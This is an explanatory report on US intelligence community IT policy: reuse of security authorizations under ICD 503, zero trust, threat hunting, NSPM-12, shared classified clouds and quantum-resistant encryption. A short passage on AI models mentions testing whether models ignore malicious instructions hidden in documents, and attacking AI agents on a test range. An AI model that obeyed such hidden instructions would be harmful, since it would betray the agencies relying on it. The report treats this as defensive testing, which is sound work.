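If the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) then wants the same program, ICD 503 requires it to accept NGA's assessment "to the maximum extent practical" without further tests, except any that DIA's own authorizing official considers necessary. That official answers to the head of DIA and would have to explain a break-in through the mapping program, but probably wouldn't have to explain an unnecessary test. A cautious official therefore has good reason to order more testing.

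If DIA's official thinks relying on NGA's work would create an unacceptable risk, the official must refer the matter to the IC CIO. The IC CIO can mediate and then make recommendations to the head of DIA, but the directive does not mention any power to overrule the agency. The IC CIO has much more control over shared services, which one agency runs for the whole community, because the IC CIO is normally their authorizing official.

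The directive requires US agencies to accept one another's assessments only as far as practical. Its rule for allies is firmer. US agencies "shall accept" authorizations that Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand grant for their own systems that handle American intelligence, if the classification levels match.

The best public evidence on duplicated assessments comes from the Department of Defense. In an October 2016 memo, *Cybersecurity Reciprocity*, its chief information officer warned about redundant testing and pointed out that existing policy "presumes acceptance" of earlier test results. The inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* (2021) examined four parts of the department, none of them an intelligence agency. It found that Transportation Command and the Defense Health Agency were sharing and reusing records properly, but that the Defense Logistics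 Agency and the Defense Human Resources Activity were not.

From December 2017, the department's shared repository, eMASS, marked each new system for sharing by default. Offices could opt out only if the system was classified or about to be retired. Logistics Agency officials opted out systems that met neither condition because they believed their systems were unique and nobody else would need the records. Neither the Logistics Agency nor the Human Resources Activity, which was reorganizing, had appointed anyone to look up other offices' records.

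The auditors identified seven components in all that had not made authorized systems available for sharing. The chief information officer's staff had not checked whether components shared their records, and did not require program managers to confirm that they had considered reuse. Both failing offices fixed their problems during the audit. The public version redacts the estimates of how much money reuse could save.

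The Air Force's internal auditors found that the service had reduced repeated testing by using five packages of common controls, which are protections that many systems share. For example, one assessment of a data center's locks and guards can cover every system in the building.

The wider problem persisted. In May 2024 the deputy secretary of defense issued another memo, *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (Department of Defense, 2024), which called for a "culture of collaboration" in testing. That December, *Driving IT Integration* (Gorman, 2024) listed the process for securing software for classified networks among the barriers that the intelligence community still had to address. As a former acting IC CIO, Gorman knows the process well, but he also has a commercial interest in the subject because he now runs a cybersecurity company.

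### What the repository and the new policies change

ICD 503 already required agencies to share their assessments and authorization documents, as appropriate. The repository should let DIA find NGA's record without knowing whom to ask. It is unclear how complete the repository is. CyberScoop described it as covering all apps that had been through a cybersecurity review, but ODNI did not claim that.

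The repository lets agencies reuse the evidence behind an approval. ExecutiveGov's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Details IC Cyber Modernization, Zero Trust Push* (2026) described it less accurately, as a way to reuse approvals. If DIA takes over and runs its own copy of the mapping program, DIA's official still has to authorize it. If NGA keeps control of the program and installs it on DIA's network, the program does not need a second authorization, but DIA must update its network's authorization and give the program permission to connect.

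The eMASS audit suggests that ODNI will also have to check that agencies both contribute records and search for them. ODNI may face more resistance than the Pentagon did, since intelligence agencies have better reasons than the Logistics Agency to think their systems are unique.

The reciprocity policies with the Department of War could matter a lot, because half of the intelligence community belongs to the department. ICD 503 requires intelligence agencies to use assessments from the rest of the department as much as possible, provided they rest on standards consistent with the community's own. New policies that aligned the two sets of standards would let agencies use more of these assessments. ODNI credited the policies with "cutting redundant authorization timelines", but did not name them or say how many days they saved.

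Congress has also tried to speed up the department's authorizations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires deadlines for authorizing officials who handle cloud-hosted products. The deadlines should encourage reuse, since accepting an existing assessment is often the fastest way to meet them.

Approving software once for many agencies could also encourage officials to accept assessments without reading them. MeriTalk reported on another audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, which covered three commercial cloud services that already had authorizations. Officials in the military services had not reviewed all the required documents, so their organizations may not have known about some of the risks.

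No comparable audit of the intelligence community's repository is public. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) from the community's inspector general (IC OIG) covers October 2025 to March 2026. None of the completed or ongoing projects it describes is specifically about reciprocity or the repository. The closest are an evaluation of ODNI's information security and an inspection of "certain national security systems".

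Figures on how often agencies accept a record without repeating the tests, and how often they refuse, would be more useful than a published count of records, since a large repository saves nothing if nobody uses it. CNSS rules already call for officials to document refusals, so some of this information should exist.

### What a reusable record contains

CNSS's *Risk Management Framework Documentation, Data Element Standards, and Reciprocity Process* (2016) requires five core documents. The table shows what DIA would learn from each.

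| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System security plan | What the program does, its parts and connections, and the controls that protect it |
| Security assessment report | Who tested it, where and how, and which controls failed or went untested |
| Risk assessment report | Who might attack it, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Plan of action and milestones | Which weaknesses remain, who will fix them and by when |
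| Authorization decision document | Who accepted the risk, on what conditions and until when |

The instruction requires the documents to identify the exact version of the program, because an assessment of version 4 may not hold for version 5. The inventory must list every component separately, so 20 identical servers need 20 entries. The assessment report must describe anything that limited the testing, and the authorizing official must state explicitly that they understand and accept the remaining risk.

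CNSS does not prescribe a format, which lets agencies keep their own templates but makes it harder to build a repository that everyone can search. If a record is too incomplete for DIA to understand the risks, DIA can refuse to rely on it.

A complete record also lists weaknesses that NGA has not fixed yet. A repository of such lists from many agencies would be very useful to a foreign spy. ODNI therefore has to restrict who can read the records, but officials need to see the weaknesses to judge the risk properly. ODNI has not explained publicly how it handles this conflict.

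### Ten full assessments or one

The following figures are invented. Suppose ten agencies want the mapping program, a full assessment takes 1,000 staff hours, and a short review of another agency's assessment takes 100.

| Approach | Full assessments | Short reviews | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agency does its own | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| One agency assesses and nine review | 1 | 9 | 1,900 |
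| Same, but three reviewers then do a full assessment anyway | 4 | 9 | 4,900 |

Reuse cuts the work by 81 percent if every review succeeds, and by 51 percent if a third of them fail. If a review takes *r* hours, a full assessment takes *F* hours, and a share *p* of reviews fail, each later agency spends *r* + *pF* hours on average. Reuse saves work as long as this is less than *F*, which is true when *p* is below 1 − *r*/*F*, or 90 percent here.

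Reusing another agency's approval doesn't always save time. Suppose a full assessment takes 26 weeks and reviewing another agency's assessment takes three. If ten agencies start on the same day and have enough assessors, they can all finish their own assessments in 26 weeks. If nine of them wait to review the first agency's results, those nine finish in 29. An agency that wants the program a year later gains much more, because it waits three weeks instead of 26.

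Even that may be optimistic, because CNSS rules call for a status update at least 60 working days (about 12 weeks) before one agency installs its system on another's network.

### Where reuse breaks down

Under the CNSS rules, DIA would not retest controls that NGA had tested and that are built into the program, since they do not change when the program moves. It would test controls that depend on how it sets the program up, and confirm that its own network supplies the protections the program relies on. The more DIA's situation differs from NGA's, the less it can reuse:

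- NGA may have switched off a feature that lets users share maps by web link, and never tested it. If DIA needs that feature, it has to test it.
- NGA may use the program for satellite images, while DIA wants to add the locations of human sources. DIA might then have to rate the program higher and add controls.
- NGA's copy may stand alone, while DIA's connects to other databases that an intruder could reach through it.
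- NGA may have accepted a weakness because it needed the program urgently. DIA could agree with every finding in the assessment and still refuse the risk, and more testing would not settle the disagreement.
- The assessment may be three years old. Attackers could have found new ways in since then, even if the program has not changed.

Accepting the assessment does not give DIA access to NGA's maps, because ICD 503 treats data sharing separately from the acceptance of security decisions.

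Reuse can also spread a mistake. Suppose an assessor has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular serious flaw. If ten agencies assess the software independently, on average two will miss the flaw, and the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they share one assessment, and their own short reviews never catch the flaw, the average is still two, but the chance that all ten miss it is 20 percent.

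The real difference is probably smaller, because assessors who use similar tools and checklists tend to miss the same flaws. The agencies' systems are also connected, so a flaw at two of them can endanger the other eight. ICD 503 likewise describes risk accepted by one agency as "effectively accepted by all".

Agencies could use some of the hours saved to make the first assessment more thorough. If they doubled it to 2,000 hours, the total would be 2,900 hours, still 71 percent less than ten separate assessments. They also need a way to warn each other. If DIA finds a flaw that NGA missed, every agency that relied on NGA's record should hear about it quickly. ODNI has not said whether the repository sends such warnings.

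### AI models that change every few months

Frequent updates make it harder for agencies to reuse approvals of AI models. With ordinary software, the vendor's list of changes can help an assessor decide what to retest. But a new AI model may behave differently in ways its developer can't list, so a test showing that the old model ignored malicious instructions hidden in a document is weak evidence that the new one will.

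Agencies can reduce the work by assessing the model separately from its platform, because the servers, logins, activity logs and network limits can stay the same when the model changes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that retesting only the model takes the first agency 200 hours and each of the other nine 20 hours, and that the company releases four models a year.

| Approach | Hours per year for ten agencies |
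|---|---|
| Every agency fully assesses every model | 40,000 |
| One agency fully assesses every model and nine review | 7,600 |
| Same for the platform and first model, then model-only tests for three updates | 3,040 |

The last approach works only if the platform can contain whatever the new model does. That is fairly easy for a model that drafts text for a person to read. A model that searches databases and sends messages is riskier, because a more capable version could use the same permissions in ways the assessors never considered. The agency might then have to reassess the permissions and connections too.

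A shared security assessment also does not establish whether the model is good enough for the job. ICD 505 leaves that decision to each agency, so DIA could accept all of NGA's security work and still have to test the model's accuracy on its own reports.

Civilian agencies have moved faster with FedRAMP, the government's program for assessing commercial cloud services once for many agencies. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn Class C certification, roughly equivalent to the old "moderate" level, through the full version of a faster process called 20x. ICD 503 allows intelligence agencies to use civilian agencies' assessments if the standards are consistent, but moving a product like Perplexity's to a classified network would change its configuration, data and connections.

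## Securing classified networks and sharing classified clouds

An authorization to operate covers only the risks officials knew about when they signed it. Intruders can still get in later, so ODNI also wants agencies to check every request for data and hunt for intruders already inside their networks. ODNI says it has made progress on both but gives no figures. In June 2026, the president's NSPM-12 authorized a four-member committee that includes the DNI to set binding security rules for all national security systems. Intelligence agencies share commercial clouds with the Department of War, which probably saves money but means one break-in can affect many organizations.

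### How a zero trust network handles one request

Suppose a Treasury intelligence analyst tracing a shell company asks for an NSA report on the company's payments. A zero trust network would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. It checks the analyst's identity. The analyst signs in with a smart card and a PIN, and the network looks up the analyst's clearance and current assignment.
2. It checks the device. A correct PIN on an unknown laptop, or on an office computer without the latest security updates, is not enough.
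3. It reads the report's label, which gives the classification and any limits on who may see it, in a form that software can process.
4. A policy program compares all this with the rules. It can allow the request, refuse it or ask for more proof of identity. If it allows the request, it opens this report and nothing else.
5. It logs the request and the result, including refusals.

The analyst's next request goes through the same checks. The policy program can block a request from the account for 3,000 reports at 2 a.m., even if the analyst is cleared to read all of them.

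Older networks rely on perimeter security, which checks people at the edge and mostly trusts them once they are inside. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* quotes a Defense Department document that describes this approach as "verify once at the perimeter". On such a network, a thief with an analyst's stolen password might be able to browse two million reports. On a zero trust network, the thief would also need an approved device and could reach only the few thousand reports that the analyst is allowed to read. Zero trust is much weaker against a disloyal analyst who steals reports that the job requires, because the analyst passes every check.

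The checks are also sometimes wrong. If 50,000 people each open 200 items a day, the network has to check 10 million requests, and wrongly refusing one in a thousand would block 10,000 legitimate ones. Administrators who loosen the rules to stop complaints could end up with a network almost as open as the old one.

### ODNI's data-centric strategy

ODNI described its new zero trust strategy in March 2026 as a "data-centric security model" that protects information wherever it is. This means attaching the protection to the data itself, so the same limits apply if someone copies it to another agency's cloud. A 2024 opinion piece in C4ISRNET named ODNI's Trusted Data Format, which packages data with its handling rules, as one way to do this.

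Zero trust depends on accurate data labels, which the agencies lack for much of their data. ODNI's *Vision for the IC Information Environment* (2024), the previous administration's technology roadmap, acknowledged that the community did not systematically tag or catalog its data. Data also often took on the classification of the network that held it, so a newspaper article on a Top Secret network could end up with Top Secret restrictions. Until the agencies fix the labels, a zero trust network will apply the wrong access rules to mislabeled data.

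It is unclear how new the strategy is. The roadmap already referred to a community zero trust strategy for 2023 to 2028. Besides the "basic" and "intermediate" targets, the roadmap scheduled enforcement of zero trust within the community's enclaves for fiscal 2028 and tentatively scheduled pilots of "advanced" services to start by 30 September 2029. ODNI did not say in March whether its strategy replaced the earlier one or changed these dates. It also did not say how many of the 18 organizations had reached the basic level by 30 September 2025, although that deadline fell within the year it was reporting on.

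There is some evidence of work at individual agencies. GovCIO Media's *5 Takeaways from DoDIIS 2026* (2026) reported that Mark Chatelain, NGA's chief information officer, said the agency's strategy included identity-based access controls and "microsegmentation", which divides a network into small zones so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next. DIA, which runs the top-secret network JWICS for the community, inspects the agencies that connect to it. GovCIO Media's *Intel CIOs Tout Zero Trust Efforts for Cyber Defenses* reported that these inspections can include red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a network to find its weaknesses.

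### Hunting for intruders who have raised no alarm

Ordinary security software raises an alarm when it detects something harmful, such as a known virus. An intruder who signs in with a stolen password and uses the network's own administrative tools may never trigger an alarm. Threat hunters therefore assume an intruder is already inside and look for traces of one.

Threat hunters start by guessing what an intruder would have to do. For example, someone with a stolen administrator account would probably sign in from a computer the administrator had never used. The hunters write a detection rule that searches the logs for such sign-ins, then sort the likely attacks from the harmless oddities. If a sign-in looks like an attack, they cut off the account, isolate the computer and look for whatever else the intruder touched. A rule that works can then run automatically all day.

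The roadmap proposed combining security events on individual computers with vulnerability scans, risk assessments, authorization records and intelligence about attackers. This would help hunters decide what to examine first, because a strange sign-in is more worrying on a server with a known, unfixed flaw. The community's Security Coordination Center, which ODNI and DIA run together, collects signs of malicious activity and distributes them to the agencies. When one agency finds a suspicious internet address, the other 17 can then search for it.

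False alarms limit how much hunters can automate. Suppose a network has 100,000 accounts, and each day 1 percent of them sign in at an unusual hour and 1 percent download an unusual amount. A rule based on just one of these behaviors would flag 1,000 accounts a day, which would take 250 hours to check at 15 minutes each. If the two behaviors were unrelated, a rule that required both would flag only about 10 accounts, which would take two and a half hours to check.

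Odd hours and large downloads are related in practice, because people who work late during a crisis also download a lot. If a fifth of the accounts with odd hours also had large downloads, a rule requiring both would flag 200 accounts a day and keep six or seven analysts busy full time. It would also miss a spy who downloads a little every night.

An automated response to a false alarm could lock an officer out during an operation. A sensible design would automate mild steps, such as asking the user to sign in again, and leave drastic ones to people.

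AI can help by learning each account's normal activity and flagging departures from it, or by summarizing evidence so that triage takes five minutes instead of 15. But a model that learns from a network with a spy already on it may treat the spy's activity as normal. NGA was only beginning to apply AI to cybersecurity in August 2026.

ODNI said in March that more automation had "dramatically" increased the speed and effectiveness of detection and response. It did not publish the most useful evidence for this, the typical time between a break-in and its discovery before and after the change. Under the roadmap, agencies were to get common standards for real-time detection in fiscal 2027 and community-wide detection and alerts in fiscal 2028, so the claim probably describes a partly built system.

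A recent military case shows how an intrusion can escape notice. The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report of 27 November, said that the Air Force had discovered hackers in Cloud One, its main shared cloud, during upgrade work, so the discovery seems to have been partly luck. Cloud One is not one of ODNI's networks, so the breach does not disprove ODNI's claim, but it is a reason to want figures supporting that claim.

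### NSPM-12 and its four-member committee

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated 12 June, governs the security of all national security systems, whether they belong to intelligence agencies, the military or civilian departments. It rescinded NSM-8, President Biden's 2022 memorandum on the same subject, and the 1990 directive that CNSS grew out of.

The re-established CNSS has four members: the Secretary of War, the DNI, the OMB director and the NSA director. Each acts through a deputy or technology official, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. In practice, the IC CIO, Douglas Cossa, fills the DNI's seat. According to ODNI, he was DIA's chief information officer until January 2025. The CIA director has no seat and can only recommend an adviser.

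Agencies must comply with the committee's directives and standards, and must at least meet NIST's civilian standards unless CNSS decides otherwise. The DNI therefore has a say over systems far outside the intelligence community, but shares decisions about the community's own systems with three other officials. Two of the four seats belong to Department of War officials, because the NSA director reports to the Secretary of War. The memorandum doesn't explain how the committee settles disagreements.

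The NSA director is also the National Manager for these systems. The role includes assessing their security, approving their encryption and testing cross-domain solutions, the devices that move data between classification levels. In an emergency, the National Manager can order an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect a system. For example, if the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service was breaking in through a remote-access program, the director could order every affected agency to disconnect it that day, without waiting for the committee.

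For routine matters, the memorandum shifts power from the NSA director to the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). CNSS must decide which of the director's standing orders as National Manager to keep and turn those into its own directives. The director then rescinds the originals. The director also cannot examine an agency's system without telling the agency's chief information officer.

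Each agency must keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it every year and make it available to the National Manager. This is a basic step, because an agency cannot patch a system it has forgotten about. But the inventory only has to give the number of systems of each kind, and the NSA could not tell from those counts which agencies run the vulnerable remote-access program.

The new rules on reporting incidents start with the National Manager, who recommends standards, including how serious an incident must be before an agency has to report it. CNSS then updates its policies, and agencies update theirs. Reports go to the National Manager or to the chief information officer for the intelligence community, the Department of War or the federal government.

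The table gives the main deadlines, all in 2026. Those marked "latest" are based on every earlier step finishing on its deadline.

| Due | Order | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July | Revise the committee's operating procedures | CNSS |
| 11 August | Issue a roadmap and policy priorities for the next calendar year | CNSS |
| 11 August | Recommend incident reporting standards | National Manager |
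| 11 August | Set up a group to settle which civilian systems count as national security systems | CNSS |
| 10 September | Review the National Manager's standing orders and all CNSS policies | CNSS |
| 10 September | Report on classified clouds for civilian agencies | CNSS, with four departments |
| 10 September | Identify changes needed in the cloud security policy | CNSS |
| 10 September | Recommend a policy on secure unclassified calls and video | National Manager |
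| 10 October | Ask cloud companies for recommended security settings | CNSS |
| 10 October (latest) | Update incident reporting policies | CNSS |
| 9 December (latest) | Finish withdrawing or aligning outdated policies | CNSS |
| 9 December (latest) | Update agencies' own incident response policies | All agencies with these systems |

It is unconfirmed whether officials met the deadlines that had passed by early December. The White House did not require CNSS to publish the results, and the committee's new guidance portal is for the systems' owners and operators. The AI governance policy that NSPM-11 required from CNSS was due only a week before four of these deadlines.

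Nextgov's commentary *NSPM-12* (2026) argued that the memorandum leaves agencies less room for delay than most because it names officials and sets hard deadlines. That is true of the committee's paperwork. However, the commentary described a 90-day window to update the cloud policy, while the memorandum only requires CNSS to identify the needed revisions within that time.

The memorandum also makes a large exception for intelligence agencies. It does not authorize anyone to interfere with the methods needed for intelligence collection or covert action, and no measure under it may "impede" the community's activities. Almost any security measure impedes someone's work a little, so an agency can cite the exception against almost any directive it dislikes. The White House presumably wanted to stop a security office from accidentally shutting down an operation, but it did not say who decides whether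 a measure impedes too much.

The main effect on suppliers may be extra requirements. A commentator quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* said that companies already following civilian standards would be better placed. Difficulties would arise where CNSS added rules for classified environments.

### Who runs the classified clouds

A classified commercial cloud uses much the same technology as an ordinary one, but the provider keeps it separate from its public services and restricts who can work on it. Agencies rent storage and computing power instead of buying their own servers. They manage what they rent through a control plane, the software that creates, changes and shuts down everything else in the cloud.

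The intelligence community and the Department of War have separate contracts with mostly the same companies. The figures below come mainly from Federal Times (2022).

| | C2E | Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Intelligence agencies | Department of War |
| Awarded | 2020 | December 2022 |
| Companies | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
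| Duration | 15 years | To June 2028 |
| Value | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Up to $9 billion |

The CIA provides commercial cloud services as a "service of common concern", which one agency supplies for the whole intelligence community. Under NSPM-12, when CNSS asks cloud companies for recommended security settings, it must leave out those that support compartmented intelligence missions, the most tightly restricted kind. The CIA and CNSS must also negotiate how to treat the CIA's existing services, so the new committee's authority is least certain over the cloud services most important to the intelligence agencies.

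The intelligence community began sharing with the Pentagon well before ODNI's 2025 effort. DVIDS's *Intel Officials Announce Community IT Enterprise Milestone* reported that, when the community was building its first shared systems, the community's chief information officer did not plan to build widely at the Secret level, where the Pentagon already had plenty of capacity. In December 2022, according to Federal Times, the two sides were arranging "co-use" agreements that would give intelligence officers access to the military's clouds near the battlefield and military users access to the community's top-secret clouds. By October 2024, FedTech (2024) reported, the intelligence community was leading on top-secret clouds and the Pentagon on secret ones to avoid duplicating work.

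ODNI may well have expanded this arrangement in 2025 or turned agreements into working data centers, but it did not originate the idea. The people who planned it years earlier deserve part of the credit for any savings.

### Testing the claim that sharing halved costs

ODNI said that sharing classified commercial data centers was "cutting costs in half" and would ultimately save hundreds of millions of dollars. It did not say which costs, over how many years, or compared with what.

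Halving is harder than it sounds. Suppose two organizations each need a data center, with yearly fixed costs of $100 million for the building, guards and network links, and another $100 million for the computing they actually use. Separately they pay $400 million. If they share one center they save one set of fixed costs but still need all the computing, so they pay $300 million and save 25 percent. If *s* is the share of costs that are fixed and *n* organizations of equal size replace *n* centers with one:

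saving = *s* × (1 − 1/*n*)

Sharing a center would halve two organizations' total costs only if all those costs were fixed, but it would halve six organizations' costs if 60 percent were fixed. ODNI's figure could therefore be right if many agencies gave up separate centers, if the companies also cut their prices, or if ODNI counted only construction costs.

The claimed savings also suggest a limited project. If "hundreds of millions" means less than $1 billion, and that is half of the original cost, the original cost was less than $2 billion. C2E alone could be worth ten times that. Unless these two totals cover different periods, ODNI seems to have halved the cost of a particular set of data centers rather than the whole cloud bill.

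The avoided spending is measured against building two separate centers, which is a fair baseline if agencies would otherwise have built both. But the two sides had been planning to share since 2022, so some of that spending may have been for centers nobody still intended to build.

Moving between clouds also costs money. In an earlier attempt at consolidation, the Pentagon canceled a $1.4 billion contract for Cloud One, and Cloud One's customers had to move to JWCC. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract* asked whether this had saved anything. An accurate figure for ODNI's savings would subtract the cost of moving.

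In mid-2026, Amazon announced up to $1 billion in credits for the 18 intelligence organizations through October 2030, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). The credits are a vendor discount, separate from the savings from sharing buildings that ODNI claimed in March. GovCon Wire reported that they cover moving work to Amazon under its existing contract and are meant to offset costs that include "vendor lock-in". They may help an agency leave another supplier, but they will also make it more dependent on Amazon. An Amazon executive told Washington Technology that a similar discount for the wider government had brought in new agencies and sped up work with existing customers.

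ODNI's claim that sharing saves money is very plausible. Sharing could halve some costs, but the claim that it saves half overall needs a published baseline before anyone should repeat it as a fact about intelligence spending.

### Secure computing for AI

Clouds have become more important as agencies adopt AI, because frontier models need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. In June 2025 Gabbard called AI applications in top-secret clouds "a game changer" (GovCIO Media, *AI in Top-Secret Clouds Is a ‘Game Changer’ for IC, DNI Says*, 2025).

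The computing roadmap that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 is supposed to give every part of the national security enterprise "adequate access" to advanced computing and to include new high-security AI computing facilities. Such access could matter most to small intelligence offices, such as the Treasury's, which cannot justify a data center of their own. Whether officials finished the roadmap by the September deadline is unconfirmed. NSPM-12 required CNSS to coordinate its report on classified clouds for civilian agencies with the roadmap, so a delay in one could easily hold up the other.

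The White House did not define the AI test range it wanted in the roadmap. The range would presumably be an isolated copy of realistic networks and data. An agency could find out there, rather than on JWICS, whether an AI agent that repairs servers might delete the wrong files. Testers could also attack the agent or give it false reports without endangering real operations. The range and the new facilities both depend on money from Congress.

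Companies are already building computing capacity for US agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) reported that Amazon planned to spend up to $50 billion on government computing and add 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, starting in 2026. That maximum is about 61 percent of the National Intelligence Program's budget request for fiscal 2027, although Amazon will spread the spending over several years and serve many other agencies. In July 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) described a plan to run systems from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, inside data centers accredited for highly classified work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, opened its own classified cloud with Amazon in June 2026 (NNSA, 2026).

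Intelligence agencies could not match this spending without giving up much of their other work, so renting makes sense. But renting deepens the dependence on a few companies that Vinh Nguyen described in the Council on Foreign Relations commentary.

### One cloud, many victims

A shared cloud can be safer than the systems it replaces. Ten small agencies may each have an overworked security team and some forgotten servers, while one large provider can employ specialists around the clock and fix a flaw for everyone at once. But an attacker who breaches the shared cloud has reached all ten agencies.

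In the Cloud One breach, for example, hackers exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, according to one of Reuters' sources, who compared the control plane to a universal remote. Cloud One runs scores of applications, including one that collates air defense radar data and another that tracks munitions at more than 200 locations. It uses four cloud companies, but using several suppliers gives little protection if an intruder controls the software that manages all of them.

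The Straits Times reported that it was not known who the hackers were or whether they had stolen anything. The Air Force still paused moves to Cloud One and blocked updates to applications already there, so staff could not fix newly disclosed flaws. In 2023 Cloud One's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against attacks, though they may have failed to detect a successful one.

A shared cloud can also endanger the threat hunters' own evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's list of Cloud One applications included a database that security teams search for signs of hackers. It is unclear whether the database was still on Cloud One when the breach happened. But an intruder who controls a cloud may be able to alter the logs that would reveal the intrusion, so hunters need a copy elsewhere.

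Intelligence agencies had a smaller breach of their own. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report of 24 November, said that hackers had entered a system for analyzing public information and that the breach affected the CIA, NGA and ODNI. People familiar with the matter said that classified material was not at risk and that they believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year. Some early signs pointed to China, but investigators did not know who was responsible. The breach is weak evidence about classified clouds, which are much harder to reach, but it shows how a breach of one system can affect three agencies.

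Shared systems can also fail without an attacker. On 17 November the NSA's classified internal network worked only intermittently. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the agency had staggered arrivals at headquarters so that tens of thousands of people would not sign in at once. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) quoted the NSA as blaming routine maintenance and saying that its critical missions were fully operational. Clayton attributed that month's outages in government and business to many organizations upgrading old systems at the same time.

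If Clayton is right, modernization causes some of these failures, at least temporarily. Zero trust could make them worse, because every request depends on the services that check identity and policy. If those services go down, analysts can't open anything, even if the rest of the network is working. Agencies therefore need backup sign-in services and a tested way to work during an outage.

How much risk sharing adds depends on what agencies share. The following comparison is approximate.

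| Shared by several agencies | Main saving | What one failure or break-in could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and guards | Much of the fixed cost | A fire or power cut could stop everyone's work, but would reveal no data |
| Servers | Less idle equipment | An intruder might cross from one agency's data to another's |
| Control plane | Fewer administrators | An intruder might change or shut down every agency's systems |
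| Encryption keys | Very little | An intruder might read everything |

Agencies can keep separate control planes and keys and still get much of the saving from the first two rows. ODNI said it shares data centers with the Department of War, but did not say whether the two also share the software that controls those centers. If each agency holds its own keys, an attacker who takes over the cloud could still cause a serious outage, and could perhaps read documents while analysts have them open, but would have much more trouble reading the stored archive.

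## Quantum computers and the replacement of encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most secure connections. As far as the public knows, nobody has built one, and experts disagree by decades about when someone will. Even so, the NSA and CNSS require US intelligence agencies to start buying quantum-resistant products on 1 January 2027 and, with some exceptions, finish replacing their old encryption by the end of 2031. The president's June 2026 order on encryption sets similar deadlines that do not apply to national security systems.

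### What ODNI said and what the agencies fund

Host's claim about quantum computing is based on ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which contains three paragraphs on the subject. ODNI wrote that the first countries to develop quantum computers will gain an "extraordinary technological advantage" in processing national security information and breaking encryption. It listed the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain as investing billions of dollars. It called the timeframe for moving to quantum computing "unclear" because of problems with hardware, software, materials and coordination between government and industry. ODNI did not mention any programme of its own.

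The intelligence agencies have funded quantum research since long before 2025. IARPA's LogiQ programme, which began in 2016, tried to combine several error-prone qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, into one more reliable "logical" qubit. A later programme, Entangled Logical Qubits, aims to link logical qubits. In January 2014 the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that a $79.7 million NSA research programme included work on a quantum computer for breaking codes. None of this shows that ODNI made quantum computing a higher priority in 2025 or 2026.

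ODNI also wrote that qubits can encode "exponentially more information than bits", which is a common simplification. A full description of 300 qubits can take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, but measuring them gives only 300 ordinary bits. A quantum computer is therefore useful only for problems, such as breaking public-key encryption, where a clever method can get the answer into those few bits.

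### Factoring 21 with Shor's method

Suppose a DIA laptop connects to an NGA server. Each machine first proves its identity with a digital signature. The two then use a public-key method to agree on a secret key, even though an eavesdropper can see every message between them. Finally they encrypt the data with a faster symmetric cipher, which uses the same key at both ends.

A quantum computer threatens the signatures and the key agreement. In RSA, a widely used public-key system, the owner multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to do this, by looking for a repeating pattern. The method works like this for 21:

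1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 21, such as 2.
2. Divide successive powers of 2 by 21 and write down the remainders. They are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they start again, so the pattern repeats every 6 steps.
3. Because the sixth remainder is 1, 2⁶ − 1 must be a multiple of 21. It is 63, which also equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9.
4. Find the largest number that divides both 21 and 7, which is 7, and the largest that divides both 21 and 9, which is 3. These are the factors of 21.

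In general, if the powers of *a* repeat every *r* steps when divided by *N*, and *r* is even, then *N* divides

(*a*^(*r*/2) − 1) × (*a*^(*r*/2) + 1)

Each bracket usually shares a factor with *N*, but some starting numbers fail. For 21, the powers of 4 repeat every 3 steps, and the method needs an even number. The powers of 5 repeat every 6 steps, but 5³ + 1 is 126, a multiple of 21, so it doesn't give a smaller factor. For a product of two different odd primes, at least half of the possible starting numbers work, so a few attempts are normally enough.

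Only the second step needs a quantum computer. The number in a 2,048-bit RSA key has 617 digits, and its pattern can take so many steps to repeat that the count also has hundreds of digits, far too many steps for an ordinary computer to list. A quantum computer can put a huge range of exponents into a combined state, calculate the remainders for all of them in one pass, and then make the unhelpful results mostly cancel out. For 21, with 512 exponents, a measurement would probably give a number close to a multiple of 512 ÷ 6, such as 85. Since 85/512 is very nearly 1/6, the pattern repeats every 6 steps. A less lucky result, such as 256, gives 1/2, and the operator has to run the calculation again.

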